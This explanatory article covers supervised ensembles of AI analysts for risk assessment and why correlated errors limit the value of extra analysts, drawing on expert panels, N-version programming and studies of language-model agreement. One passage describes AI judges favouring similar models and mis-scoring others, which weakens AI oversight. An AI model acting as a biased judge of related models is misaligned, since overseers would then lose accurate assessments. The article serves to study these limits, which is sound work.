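# Supervised ensembles of AI analysts for risk assessment, and the errors they share

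## What a supervised ensemble of AI analysts is

A supervised ensemble of AI analysts is a way of assessing risk in which several AI agents answer the same question separately and a supervisor compares and combines their reports. It adapts the old practice of consulting a panel of experts about uncertain dangers instead of a single adviser. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of an analyst's work at low cost. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), one quantitative risk model can take experts with rare skills up to a month of part-time work, whereas a language model can produce the same kind of estimates quickly and repeatedly. However, repetition alone does not make an assessment reliable. An ensemble is useful to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and agents built on the same or similar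 models often make the same ones.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) follow the international standards in dividing risk assessment into three parts: identifying risks, analysing their causes, consequences and likelihood, and deciding whether they are acceptable. They place scenario analysis under identification, where an organisation describes several plausible futures and looks for the risks in each. They caution that there is little evidence that scenarios developed in this way actually occur, and that the exercise depends heavily on what the participants know. For AI analysts, a wider sense of scenario analysis is more suitable, which includes describing ways harm could come about and judging how likely and severe each one is.

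An analyst agent is a language model together with the instructions and tools (such as a search engine or a database of past incidents) it uses to produce its own risk assessment. A run is one complete assessment by one agent, and the same model can run several times on the same question. The ensemble is the set of analyst agents that receive the question. The supervisor, who may be a person or another AI system, sets the question, compares the assessments and decides what to pass on.

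Many systems with several AI agents are not ensembles in this sense. In *AutoMARS* (2026), a framework for comparing supply-chain risks at two locations, a manager agent splits the task into domains, collects evidence from a specialist agent for each, and submits its conclusion to another agent that can send it back for revision. This lets the system cover many domains, but it yields only one opinion on each. If the flooding specialist misreads its evidence, there is no second report on flooding to reveal the mistake. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system much closer to a supervised ensemble, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents independently research the same yes-or-no question about the future, and a supervisor agent then examines where they differ.

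### One assessment, from question to final report

In an invented case, a hospital group wants to know the probability that ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, will close its emergency departments for at least 48 hours within a year. The supervisor first settles the wording of the question so that every agent estimates the probability of the same event. Otherwise, one agent might count a slow day with paper records as a closure, and its estimate would differ from the others only because of the wording.

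Each analyst agent then works alone, gathering evidence, describing the routes by which an attack could lead to a closure, and estimating how likely they are. One method is to break a route into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack with four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. It calculates the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the necessary steps, each conditional on the step before it. If an attacker has a 50% chance of entering a network and, once inside, a 40% chance of encrypting the critical systems, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Breaking a route into steps lets the supervisor see at which step two reports differ.

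Each analyst should report more than one number. Murray and colleagues asked their human experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between those two values, and their reasons. The supervisor can then compare the reports. If they are lists of risks, *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) proposes merging the overlapping entries, scoring them, and checking the agents' scores for outliers and systematic differences. If they are probabilities, the supervisor can follow the method of Alur and colleagues, whose supervisor agent reads the reasoning behind each forecast, identifies the points in dispute, and searches for evidence that might settle them, such as how often the event has happened before. The agent's revised forecast replaces the plain average only when the agent rates its confidence in the revision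 as high.

The final report gives the combined estimate, the spread of the individual estimates, and the unresolved disputes. *Towards automated data analysis* (2026) argues that people need to supervise both the procedure and its results, because language models still invent facts and produce flawed output. An AI supervisor does not remove that need, since it can have the same faults.

In the invented hospital case, the ensemble consists of three models, each run twice. Their estimates of the probability of a closure are as follows.

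| Invented example | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 5% |
| Model B | 6% | 8% |
| Model C | 15% | 20% |

### Why one report is not enough

If the hospital group in the invented example had commissioned a single run, it might have received the 4% report with no hint that another agent, given the same question, would arrive at 20%. A reader cannot tell from a single report which of its judgments would change in a second run.

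An agent's own statement of uncertainty is a poor substitute for a second run. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one would hope. Among nine human experts, the correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Language models playing experts applied uncertainty even less consistently on average.

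Alur and colleagues call individual forecasting runs unstable because a run may miss key information or rely too heavily on the wrong historical frequency, and randomness in the language model's output occasionally produces an outlier. They compared single runs with averaged forecasts on 498 questions using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A single run scored 0.1182, and the mean forecast of ten runs scored 0.1140. On a second, larger set of questions, most of the improvement came from the first five runs, and ten more added little.

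The improvement is real but small, under 4% of the score. Part of the remaining score comes from uncertainty about the future, which no forecaster can remove, and part comes from errors that all the runs share.

### Random error and shared error

Comparing small probabilities in log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1−p)), helps show why averaging removes one kind of error and leaves the other. An increase from 1% to 2% doubles the expected number of disasters, while an increase from 50% to 51% hardly changes it, though both are one percentage point. In log-odds, the first increase is about 0.7 and the second only 0.04. The choice of scale also affects averages. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 3.2%.

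Now let t be the right answer in log-odds, and suppose that run i gives the estimate t + b + eᵢ. The term b is an error that every run shares. The term eᵢ is random: it differs from run to run, averages zero and has variance σ². If the random parts are independent of one another, the expected squared error of the average of n runs is

b² + σ²/n.

Ten runs cut the second term to a tenth of its size. No number of runs touches the first.

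Alur and colleagues found a shared error of this sort in their own system. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. Averaging ten such forecasts does not remove the hedging. A separate correction that pushes forecasts away from 50% improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced. Alur and colleagues took the strength of the correction from earlier work and did not tune it to their test questions, which makes the gain more believable. A similar correction also improved the forecasts of human experts, so the gain is not entirely due to a quirk of language models.

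Shared error is harder to notice when nobody knows the right answer, as in Murray and colleagues' comparison of human and simulated experts on ransomware attacks against small companies. Nine human experts and five simulated ones, all Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional profiles, estimated how much AI assistance would increase the risk. The simulated experts agreed with one another more closely than the humans did. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. Murray and colleagues note that the narrow spread could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity among the profiles. The true values are unknown, so the humans may have been the ones in error, and the close agreement among the simulated experts does not show which group was more accurate.

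Most errors are partly shared. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two analysts' errors move together across questions. To calculate ρ, the supervisor records how far each analyst was too high or too low on each of a set of reference questions whose answers are known or independently estimated. ρ is 1 if one analyst's errors rise in a straight line with the other's, and 0 if the errors have no linear relation. It cannot be calculated from the six estimates in the invented hospital example, because they all answer one question. If two analysts overstate every risk by the same constant amount, this shared bias appears in their average error but does not change ρ, because a correlation is calculated from deviations around the average. Apart from such bias, the higher ρ is, the less a second analyst adds to the first.

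### The human precedents

Human panels raise the same problem. Experts may have read the same literature, and in a meeting they may defer to whoever speaks first or holds the senior post. The Delphi method, which grew out of military research at the RAND Corporation, was an early attempt to deal with that deference. Khodyakov (2023) identifies a 1963 article by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer as the first journal publication on the method. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) names three features: participants' opinions stay anonymous, participants receive controlled feedback over several rounds, and a statistic expresses the group's answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which participants must defend or reconsider answers that fall outside the middle half of the group's answers.

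Researchers disagree about how well the method works. Koessler and Schuett report that for known quantities and near-term forecasts it is usually more accurate than the average of individual judgments or an unstructured group discussion, but they found only one study of its long-term accuracy. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Dalkey reported that the spread of answers usually narrows from round to round. This can happen because participants learn from each other's reasons or because they drift towards the majority, so agreement after feedback is weaker evidence than agreement in the first round.

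Later methods of structured expert elicitation, the collection of expert estimates under fixed rules, no longer aim for consensus. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then privately estimate again. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to rank emerging issues. Its participants scored anonymously in both rounds and used the discussion to clarify ambiguous language and share information. Their scores were combined arithmetically. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) applied the protocol to natural resource management in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They object that expert judgment in that field often comes from informal and largely untested procedures. Delphi and IDEA both collect private estimates before any exchange of views. A supervised ensemble does the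 same by isolating the analyst agents from one another until they have reported.

### A current use in banking

Banks use scenario analysis to estimate rare but very large losses from events such as cyberattacks or the mis-selling of products, and they must then defend their assumptions to internal reviewers. *Industrialising the challenge process* is a sponsored interview about using AI for the reviewers' work, with Patrick Naim, chief executive of the risk-modelling firm Elseware, and Nedim Baruh, a head of operational risk measurement at JPMorganChase. Baruh says that formal challenges typically happen only once every year or two, and that independent expert panels are hard to assemble.

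Elseware's system, TrustAgent, starts from a human estimate, for example a 5% probability that attackers will flood a bank's servers with traffic and disrupt its services for more than four hours. A search agent looks for sources that could challenge the figure. The next step is to compare each source with the exact scenario, since a report of hundreds of attacks on banks may contain little about attacks that last more than four hours. The last step is to decide whether the source supports the estimate, contradicts it or is irrelevant. Elseware has a commercial interest in the approach, although Naim calls TrustAgent "more of a research framework than a product" for now. Both men spoke in a personal capacity and offered no test results.

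TrustAgent is not an ensemble, because the machine only gathers evidence against a person's number. Naim limits it to this role because he considers it too unstable to have AI generate or quantify a scenario, since a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. Repeated runs partly address this problem. He also thinks language models are partly backward-looking, because they build on existing knowledge and do not explore new territory. If he is right, several analyst agents could all overlook the same new kind of attack, and averaging their reports would not correct the omission.

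## What correlated errors do to the value of extra analysts

Each extra analyst costs money and takes time, so a supervisor needs some idea of how much accuracy it adds. For numerical estimates, this can be calculated with a short formula, which shows that further analysts can add almost nothing when the error correlation ρ is high. Yes-or-no judgments are harder to summarise, because the same ρ can arise when analysts fail together on a few questions or when they have a slight tendency to err together on many.

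### Averaging numerical estimates

Suppose n analysts each estimate a probability in log-odds, each analyst's error has variance σ² across questions, and the errors of any two analysts have the same correlation ρ. Here σ² measures all the variation in an analyst's error, not only the random part it measured in the earlier expression b² + σ²/n.

The variance of the sum of the errors has two components. The n individual variances contribute σ² each, and every ordered pair of analysts contributes a covariance of ρσ². There are n(n−1) such pairs. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², so the variance of the average is

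[nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n].

Adding analysts shrinks the (1−ρ)/n term towards zero but doesn't change the ρ term. Any constant bias the analysts share adds its square to the mean squared error of their average.

The effective number of analysts is the number with uncorrelated errors that would give the same variance. Since m uncorrelated analysts give σ²/m, setting the two expressions equal yields

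m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.77, a value chosen here to represent very similar analysts, three analysts count as 1.18 independent analysts, and the count approaches 1.30 as more are added. Three analysts at ρ = 0.2 count as 2.14, more than any number of analysts at ρ = 0.77.

| Analysts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
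| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.26 |
| Endlessly many | no limit | 5 | 2 | 1.30 |

In the invented hospital case, suppose the true probability of a closure is 6% and an analyst's typical error (one standard deviation) is 1 in log-odds. An analyst who errs by that much reports 2.3% or 14.8%. If three analysts have uncorrelated errors, a typical error in their average produces an estimate of 3.5% or 10.2%. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.77, the estimate is 2.5% or 13.8%, which is hardly better than a single analyst's.

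Real ensembles rarely have the same correlation between every pair of analysts, but the derivation still works if each pair contributes its own covariance. The invented hospital ensemble has three models, each run twice. If the error correlation were 0.9 between two runs of the same model and 0.5 between runs of different models, the six runs would count as 1.54 analysts. Running each of the three models once would give 1.50, and adding a fourth model would raise this to 1.60 with only four runs.

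Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they calculated the error variance that remains after a decision maker consults a group of equally correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts that would leave the same variance. They focused on jointly normal errors because the joint normal distribution is easy to handle and often a reasonable approximation. Their upper bounds on the precision of dependent sources tended to be "remarkably low".

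That paper concludes that consulting many human experts is often not worthwhile, although agreement between judges varies considerably by field. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, also treats dependent experts as worth a smaller number of independent ones, but he could give the exact number only in some cases and upper and lower bounds in others. The formula above applies when analysts are equally accurate and their estimates are combined in a plain average, and it is a rough guide when their accuracy differs.

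### Majority votes and trap questions

Risk assessments often include yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a hospital's backups would survive a ransomware attack. The classic result on combining such judgments is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each has the same probability p of being right, with p above one half, then the probability that a simple majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

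If five independent analysts are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. Exactly three are right on 20.5% of questions, four on 41.0% and all five on 32.8%, with each figure rounded.

If 10% of the questions are now traps, on which each analyst is right only 10% of the time, each analyst must be right 87.8% of the time on the other questions to keep the average accuracy at 80%. In the invented hospital case, a trap might be a question about backups on which every public source contains the same outdated claim. Within each type of question, the analysts still err independently.

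The majority of five analysts is right 98.5% of the time on ordinary questions, less than 1% of the time on traps, and 88.7% of the time overall. Adding analysts moves accuracy towards 100% on ordinary questions and towards zero on traps, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 90% however many are added.

| Five analysts, each right 80% of the time on average | Independent errors | 10% trap questions |
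|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94.2% | 88.7% |
| Limit with endlessly many analysts | 100% | 90% |
| All five agree | 32.8% | 52.8% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 0.1% | 11.2% |

The last two rows matter most to a supervisor who relies on agreement. With traps, the analysts agree unanimously more often, but their unanimous verdicts are wrong about a hundred times as often. Adding analysts does not help either. Each analyst is slightly more likely to give the wrong answer to a trap (90%) than the right answer to an ordinary question (87.8%), and this difference compounds with each added analyst. With twenty analysts, a unanimous verdict would be wrong 15.5% of the time.

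If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the correlation between two analysts in this example is only 0.34. A supervisor who saw only that figure would not know that voting cannot help on a tenth of the questions. The majority can even be more accurate when analysts are positively correlated than when they are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) constructs a panel of three in which each adviser is right 70% of the time and the correlation is about 0.52. All three are right on half of the questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and all three are wrong on 20%. The majority is therefore right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for independent advisers. The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often more than half of the analysts are wrong together, and the correlation between pairs does not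 determine how often that happens.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same difficulty in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams separately write programs from one specification, a computer runs them all on the same input, and the system follows the majority output. If each program failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, a majority of three would fail on about three inputs in a million. Some engineers argued that each program would therefore need less testing. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself when their outputs differed by too much.

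In 1986 Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Graduate students and advanced undergraduates at two universities, in Virginia and California, were asked to write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and they asked questions by email so that nobody would pass on hints in conversation. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults.

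Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

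The common faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university does not explain the result. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot the case of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no fault of this kind in the specification.

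Interest in N-version programming has returned now that language models can write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. The lower cost removes an old obstacle to producing the versions, but it does not make their faults independent.

### Why some inputs defeat everyone

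Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even when their authors never communicated. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two programs are independent random draws from this population, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

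E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability of a joint failure under independence. The variance of θ is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds it, and is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. The programs' failures can therefore still be correlated even though working separately makes the choice of programs independent.

The trap example has the same structure. An analyst is wrong with probability 0.122 on ordinary questions and 0.9 on traps. Two analysts are both wrong on 9.4% of questions, compared with 4% if every question were equally hard. Isolating AI analysts from one another cannot remove this excess, because each is still likely to get the trap questions wrong when working alone.

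Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies in practice, so they calculated what would follow from several plausible patterns. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the majority's probability of failure below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

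In another pattern, more than half of the possible programs fail on a few inputs. Adding programs then cannot push the failure probability below the frequency of those inputs, just as the majority in the trap example cannot get past 90%. Eckhardt and Lee also found a pattern in which seven programs do better than any larger number. Beyond seven, the increased chance of failure on the hardest inputs outweighs the gains on the easier ones.

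These results assume that all the programs come from one population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and finds that using different methods lowers the probability of simultaneous failure. If one method fails on input x with probability θ₁(x) and another with probability θ₂(x), the probability that both fail exceeds the value under independence by the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂, instead of by a variance. This covariance can be small, or even negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This implies that an extra AI analyst is worth most when the questions it is likely to get wrong differ from those the other analysts are likely to get wrong.

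### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics mainly argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered service. They also objected that the problem was small, that the testing was inadequate, and that the programmers were students on a class project.

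Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of these experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. As far as they could find, the UCLA experiment that the critics cited as contrary evidence had never tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. Knight and Leveson cited a larger experiment led by NASA, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. According to them, its results were also inconsistent with independence, even though it used a development method close to the one the critics recommended and one of the critics was on the team.

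In another objection, one critic argued that Knight and Leveson had counted every case in which a majority of programs failed, although a voting system produces a wrong result only when the failed programs give similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no usable output has also failed. The distinction has some value for a panel of analysts, because analysts who are wrong in different ways at least alert the supervisor to a problem. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the analysts who get it wrong give the same answer.

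The two sides also disagreed about what makes programs diverse. Knight and Leveson said that the 64-page specification in the UCLA experiment prescribed algorithms and data structures in such detail that the programs were nearly identical in design. Their own specification stated what the program must do and left the method open. Very detailed instructions to analyst agents prevent misunderstandings, but they may similarly lead every agent to take the same approach.

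The critics were right that one small problem cannot settle the question for all software, and Knight and Leveson had said so in the original paper. They never concluded that the method was useless. In their data, a single program failed on average on 0.07% of inputs and a majority of three failed on 0.004%, an improvement by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed on roughly 0.0001% of inputs, so assuming independence understated the actual failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

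Testing cannot always show how large this gap is. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. An ensemble that assesses rare disasters faces a related problem, because there are few such disasters to check its answers against.

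### How often the analysts split

A supervisor who does not know the right answer can still see how the analysts divide. Sasahara and colleagues work out what to expect from n independent advisers who are each right with probability p. They define a visible split as at least two votes on each side, so that a lone dissenter does not count. With q = 1 − p and at least four advisers, the probability of a split is

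1 − qⁿ⁻¹(np + q) − pⁿ⁻¹(nq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. As n grows, both terms approach zero and a split becomes nearly certain, even though the majority also becomes nearly certain to be right. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel splits on about 61% of questions. A divided panel is therefore not in itself evidence that the advisers are poor or that the method has failed.

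When advisers are at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is more likely than a split, whatever the size of the panel. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely as the panel grows, first with 32 advisers at 75% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 6 at 60%. Sasahara and colleagues propose these sizes as reference points for studying how a system should present disagreement to its users. The sizes are no reason to stop adding advisers, because a split panel can still have a correct majority.

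The margin of a vote helps show how likely the majority is to be right, so a narrow majority deserves less trust. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

Correlation usually makes a panel look more united. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels in which a hidden common factor influences every adviser, with its strength set by the correlation between the advisers' underlying scores. With 14 independent advisers, each 70% accurate, the panel splits on about 95% of questions. This fell to 82.5% at a correlation of 0.2 and to 63% at 0.5. Unanimous errors rose from one question in twenty million under independence to about one in 2,000 at 0.2 and one in 66 at 0.5. The paper has no data from real AI panels.

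Sasahara and colleagues suggest using this shortfall in splits, which they call a dissent deficit, as a sign of dependence. A supervisor would estimate the analysts' accuracy on questions with known answers, calculate how often they would split if they were independent, and compare that with how often they do. The five analysts in the trap example would split on about 11% of questions, while five independent analysts of the same average accuracy would split on about 26%. The sign can fail, because correlated errors don't always reduce splits. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of four with positively correlated errors that splits on 40% of questions, compared with 26% for an independent panel.

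Unequal difficulty can produce a deficit too. Sasahara and colleagues mix questions on which each of 14 advisers is right 51% of the time with an equal number on which each is right 89% of the time. Average accuracy is 70%, but compared with advisers who are right 70% of the time on every question, splits fall from 95% of questions to 73%, and the majority's accuracy falls from 94% to 76%. They advise adjusting for difficulty before attributing a deficit to dependence. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, however, variation in difficulty is what makes failures coincide. A supervisor who cannot tell in advance which questions are hard loses the same amount of accuracy under either description.

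Repeated runs of one model show the limits of counting votes most clearly. If the runs are independent samples under fixed settings, the formula for splits holds exactly for each question, with p as the model's accuracy on that question. But the formula gives the same result when p and q are swapped. Five runs split on 8.1% of questions that the model gets right 90% of the time, and just as often on traps that it gets right only 10% of the time. Telling the two kinds of question apart therefore requires evidence from outside the panel.

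## Evidence that language models make the same mistakes

How much an extra analyst adds depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the other analysts, which has to be measured. Researchers have measured this correlation, or something close to it, on exam questions, forecasts, software security findings and simulated trades. None of these tasks is quite the same as estimating the probability of a rare disaster.

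### Exam questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

Two good models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and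 97.5% of the pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement. The last row below is the sum of the coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
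| Different developers, average accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Added if the developer is the same | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Added if the base architecture is the same | 0.08 | not available |
| Added if both models are more accurate | 0.05 | 0.14 |

On Hugging Face, where the models are open and many are variants of one another, a common origin increases agreement on wrong answers more than accuracy does. On Helm, accuracy has the larger effect. Two accurate Helm models from different developers would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss, compared with about 62% for two average models from the same developer.

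Models from different developers can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A supervisor choosing models by developer would have counted them as separate analysts.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and considers the probability a model gives each option. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's team also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that a model judging other models' answers favours models similar to itself.

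Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem with judges on their own data. They took the most accurate model from each developer and scored the other models as if its answers were correct. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had given them too. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. An AI supervisor that checks reports against its own answers could fail in the same way.

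Rating résumés is a little closer to an analyst's work than answering exam questions is. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and they rated 450 of the pairings by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Having the same developer made no clear difference. Human ratings of résumés are subjective, and any quirk in them affects every model's error, which raises the correlation.

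They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had picked applicants independently at random. Some of the rejected applicants may simply have been unsuitable. Firms that used the latest model from each developer hired better applicants than firms that used random models, because the latest models' greater accuracy outweighed the greater similarity of their errors.

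All of these tests asked the models to choose or rate something, but a risk analyst also has to think of ways harm could come about. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. If this is also true of scenario analysis, several models may list similar scenarios and miss the same ones.

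### Forecasts

Forecasts are closer to what a risk analyst produces. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes all became known between 2019 and 2025. Each model received the question with some background and returned a single probability without giving reasons.

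Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs of models at 0.75 and 0.74, for a mean of 0.77. Because the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. Without them, the mean correlation was 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise" and counts them as about 1.3 independent forecasters. The earlier formula gives a lower figure, 1.18, for three models with a correlation of 0.77.

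The correlation, however, overstates how much the models' misjudgments had in common. Every model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so the errors correlate even when the misjudgments are independent. Suppose that every event has a true probability of 50%, and that two forecasters miss this figure by independent amounts, typically 20 percentage points. The outcome adds a shared variance of 0.25 to both forecasters' errors, and each forecaster's misjudgment adds a separate 0.04. Their errors would then correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though they share no misjudgment.

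The Metaculus community's forecasts allow a rough correction for uncertainty that nobody could have removed. The community's Brier score on these questions was 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Excluding their average bias, the models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, and a typical pair shared 77% of it, or about 0.12. If the community's 0.084 was all unavoidable uncertainty, and the models had no hidden knowledge of the outcomes, subtracting 0.084 from both the total and the shared variance leaves about 0.04 shared out of 0.08, a correlation of about 0.5. If the community could have avoided some of its errors, the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.77. At 0.5, three models are worth only 1.5 analysts with independent errors.

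Spiro also writes that the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, citing a 2014 article by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. An earlier version of their work, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), does not contain this range, and its results suggest higher correlations. It analysed about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists, with a typical panel of around 33. Averaging a whole panel gave an error 21% smaller than that of its average member. By the formula for averages, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, whereas a correlation of 0.3 would give an improvement of about 43%. In laboratory studies where people estimated quantities such as temperatures and prices, the improvement was 37%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4.

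These conversions are approximate, and both the economists' errors and the models' errors partly reflect shocks that nobody foresaw. The conversions still cast doubt on Spiro's claim that the models' errors correlate three to five times as strongly as people's. A fair comparison would measure individual people and individual models on the same questions.

All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, a shared bias that a correlation does not measure. In a risk question, yes usually means that something bad will happen, so this bias would overstate the danger. Hedging towards 50%, a tendency that Alur and colleagues corrected in their own system, would produce the same bias on any set of questions where the answer is mostly no.

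### Security findings and trades

Programs that scan software for weaknesses raise many false alarms, and someone has to decide which findings are real. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report on a tool for examining the records of AI agents, describes four agents doing this work. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each agent judged the same 2,737 findings using the same tools for reading and searching code, with a limit of 20 steps per finding.

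All four agents were wrong on 574 findings. If each had erred independently at its own rate, all four would have been wrong on about 120. However, 265 of the 574 came from a single code repository whose labels may be wrong. The agents often called its code vulnerable when the benchmark did not, and Dar thinks the code they cited looks exploitable. If so, the agents agreed on the correct answer and the benchmark was wrong. Without that repository, all four were wrong on 309 findings, where independent errors would have produced about 65.

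Most of the agents' errors were false alarms. In a sample of runs, they called between 45% and 63% of findings vulnerable, although only 11% of all findings were real according to the labels. An agent that dismissed every finding would have been right 89% of the time but would have missed every real vulnerability. A supervisor who took the agents' agreement as confirmation would have sent engineers to fix a large amount of harmless code.

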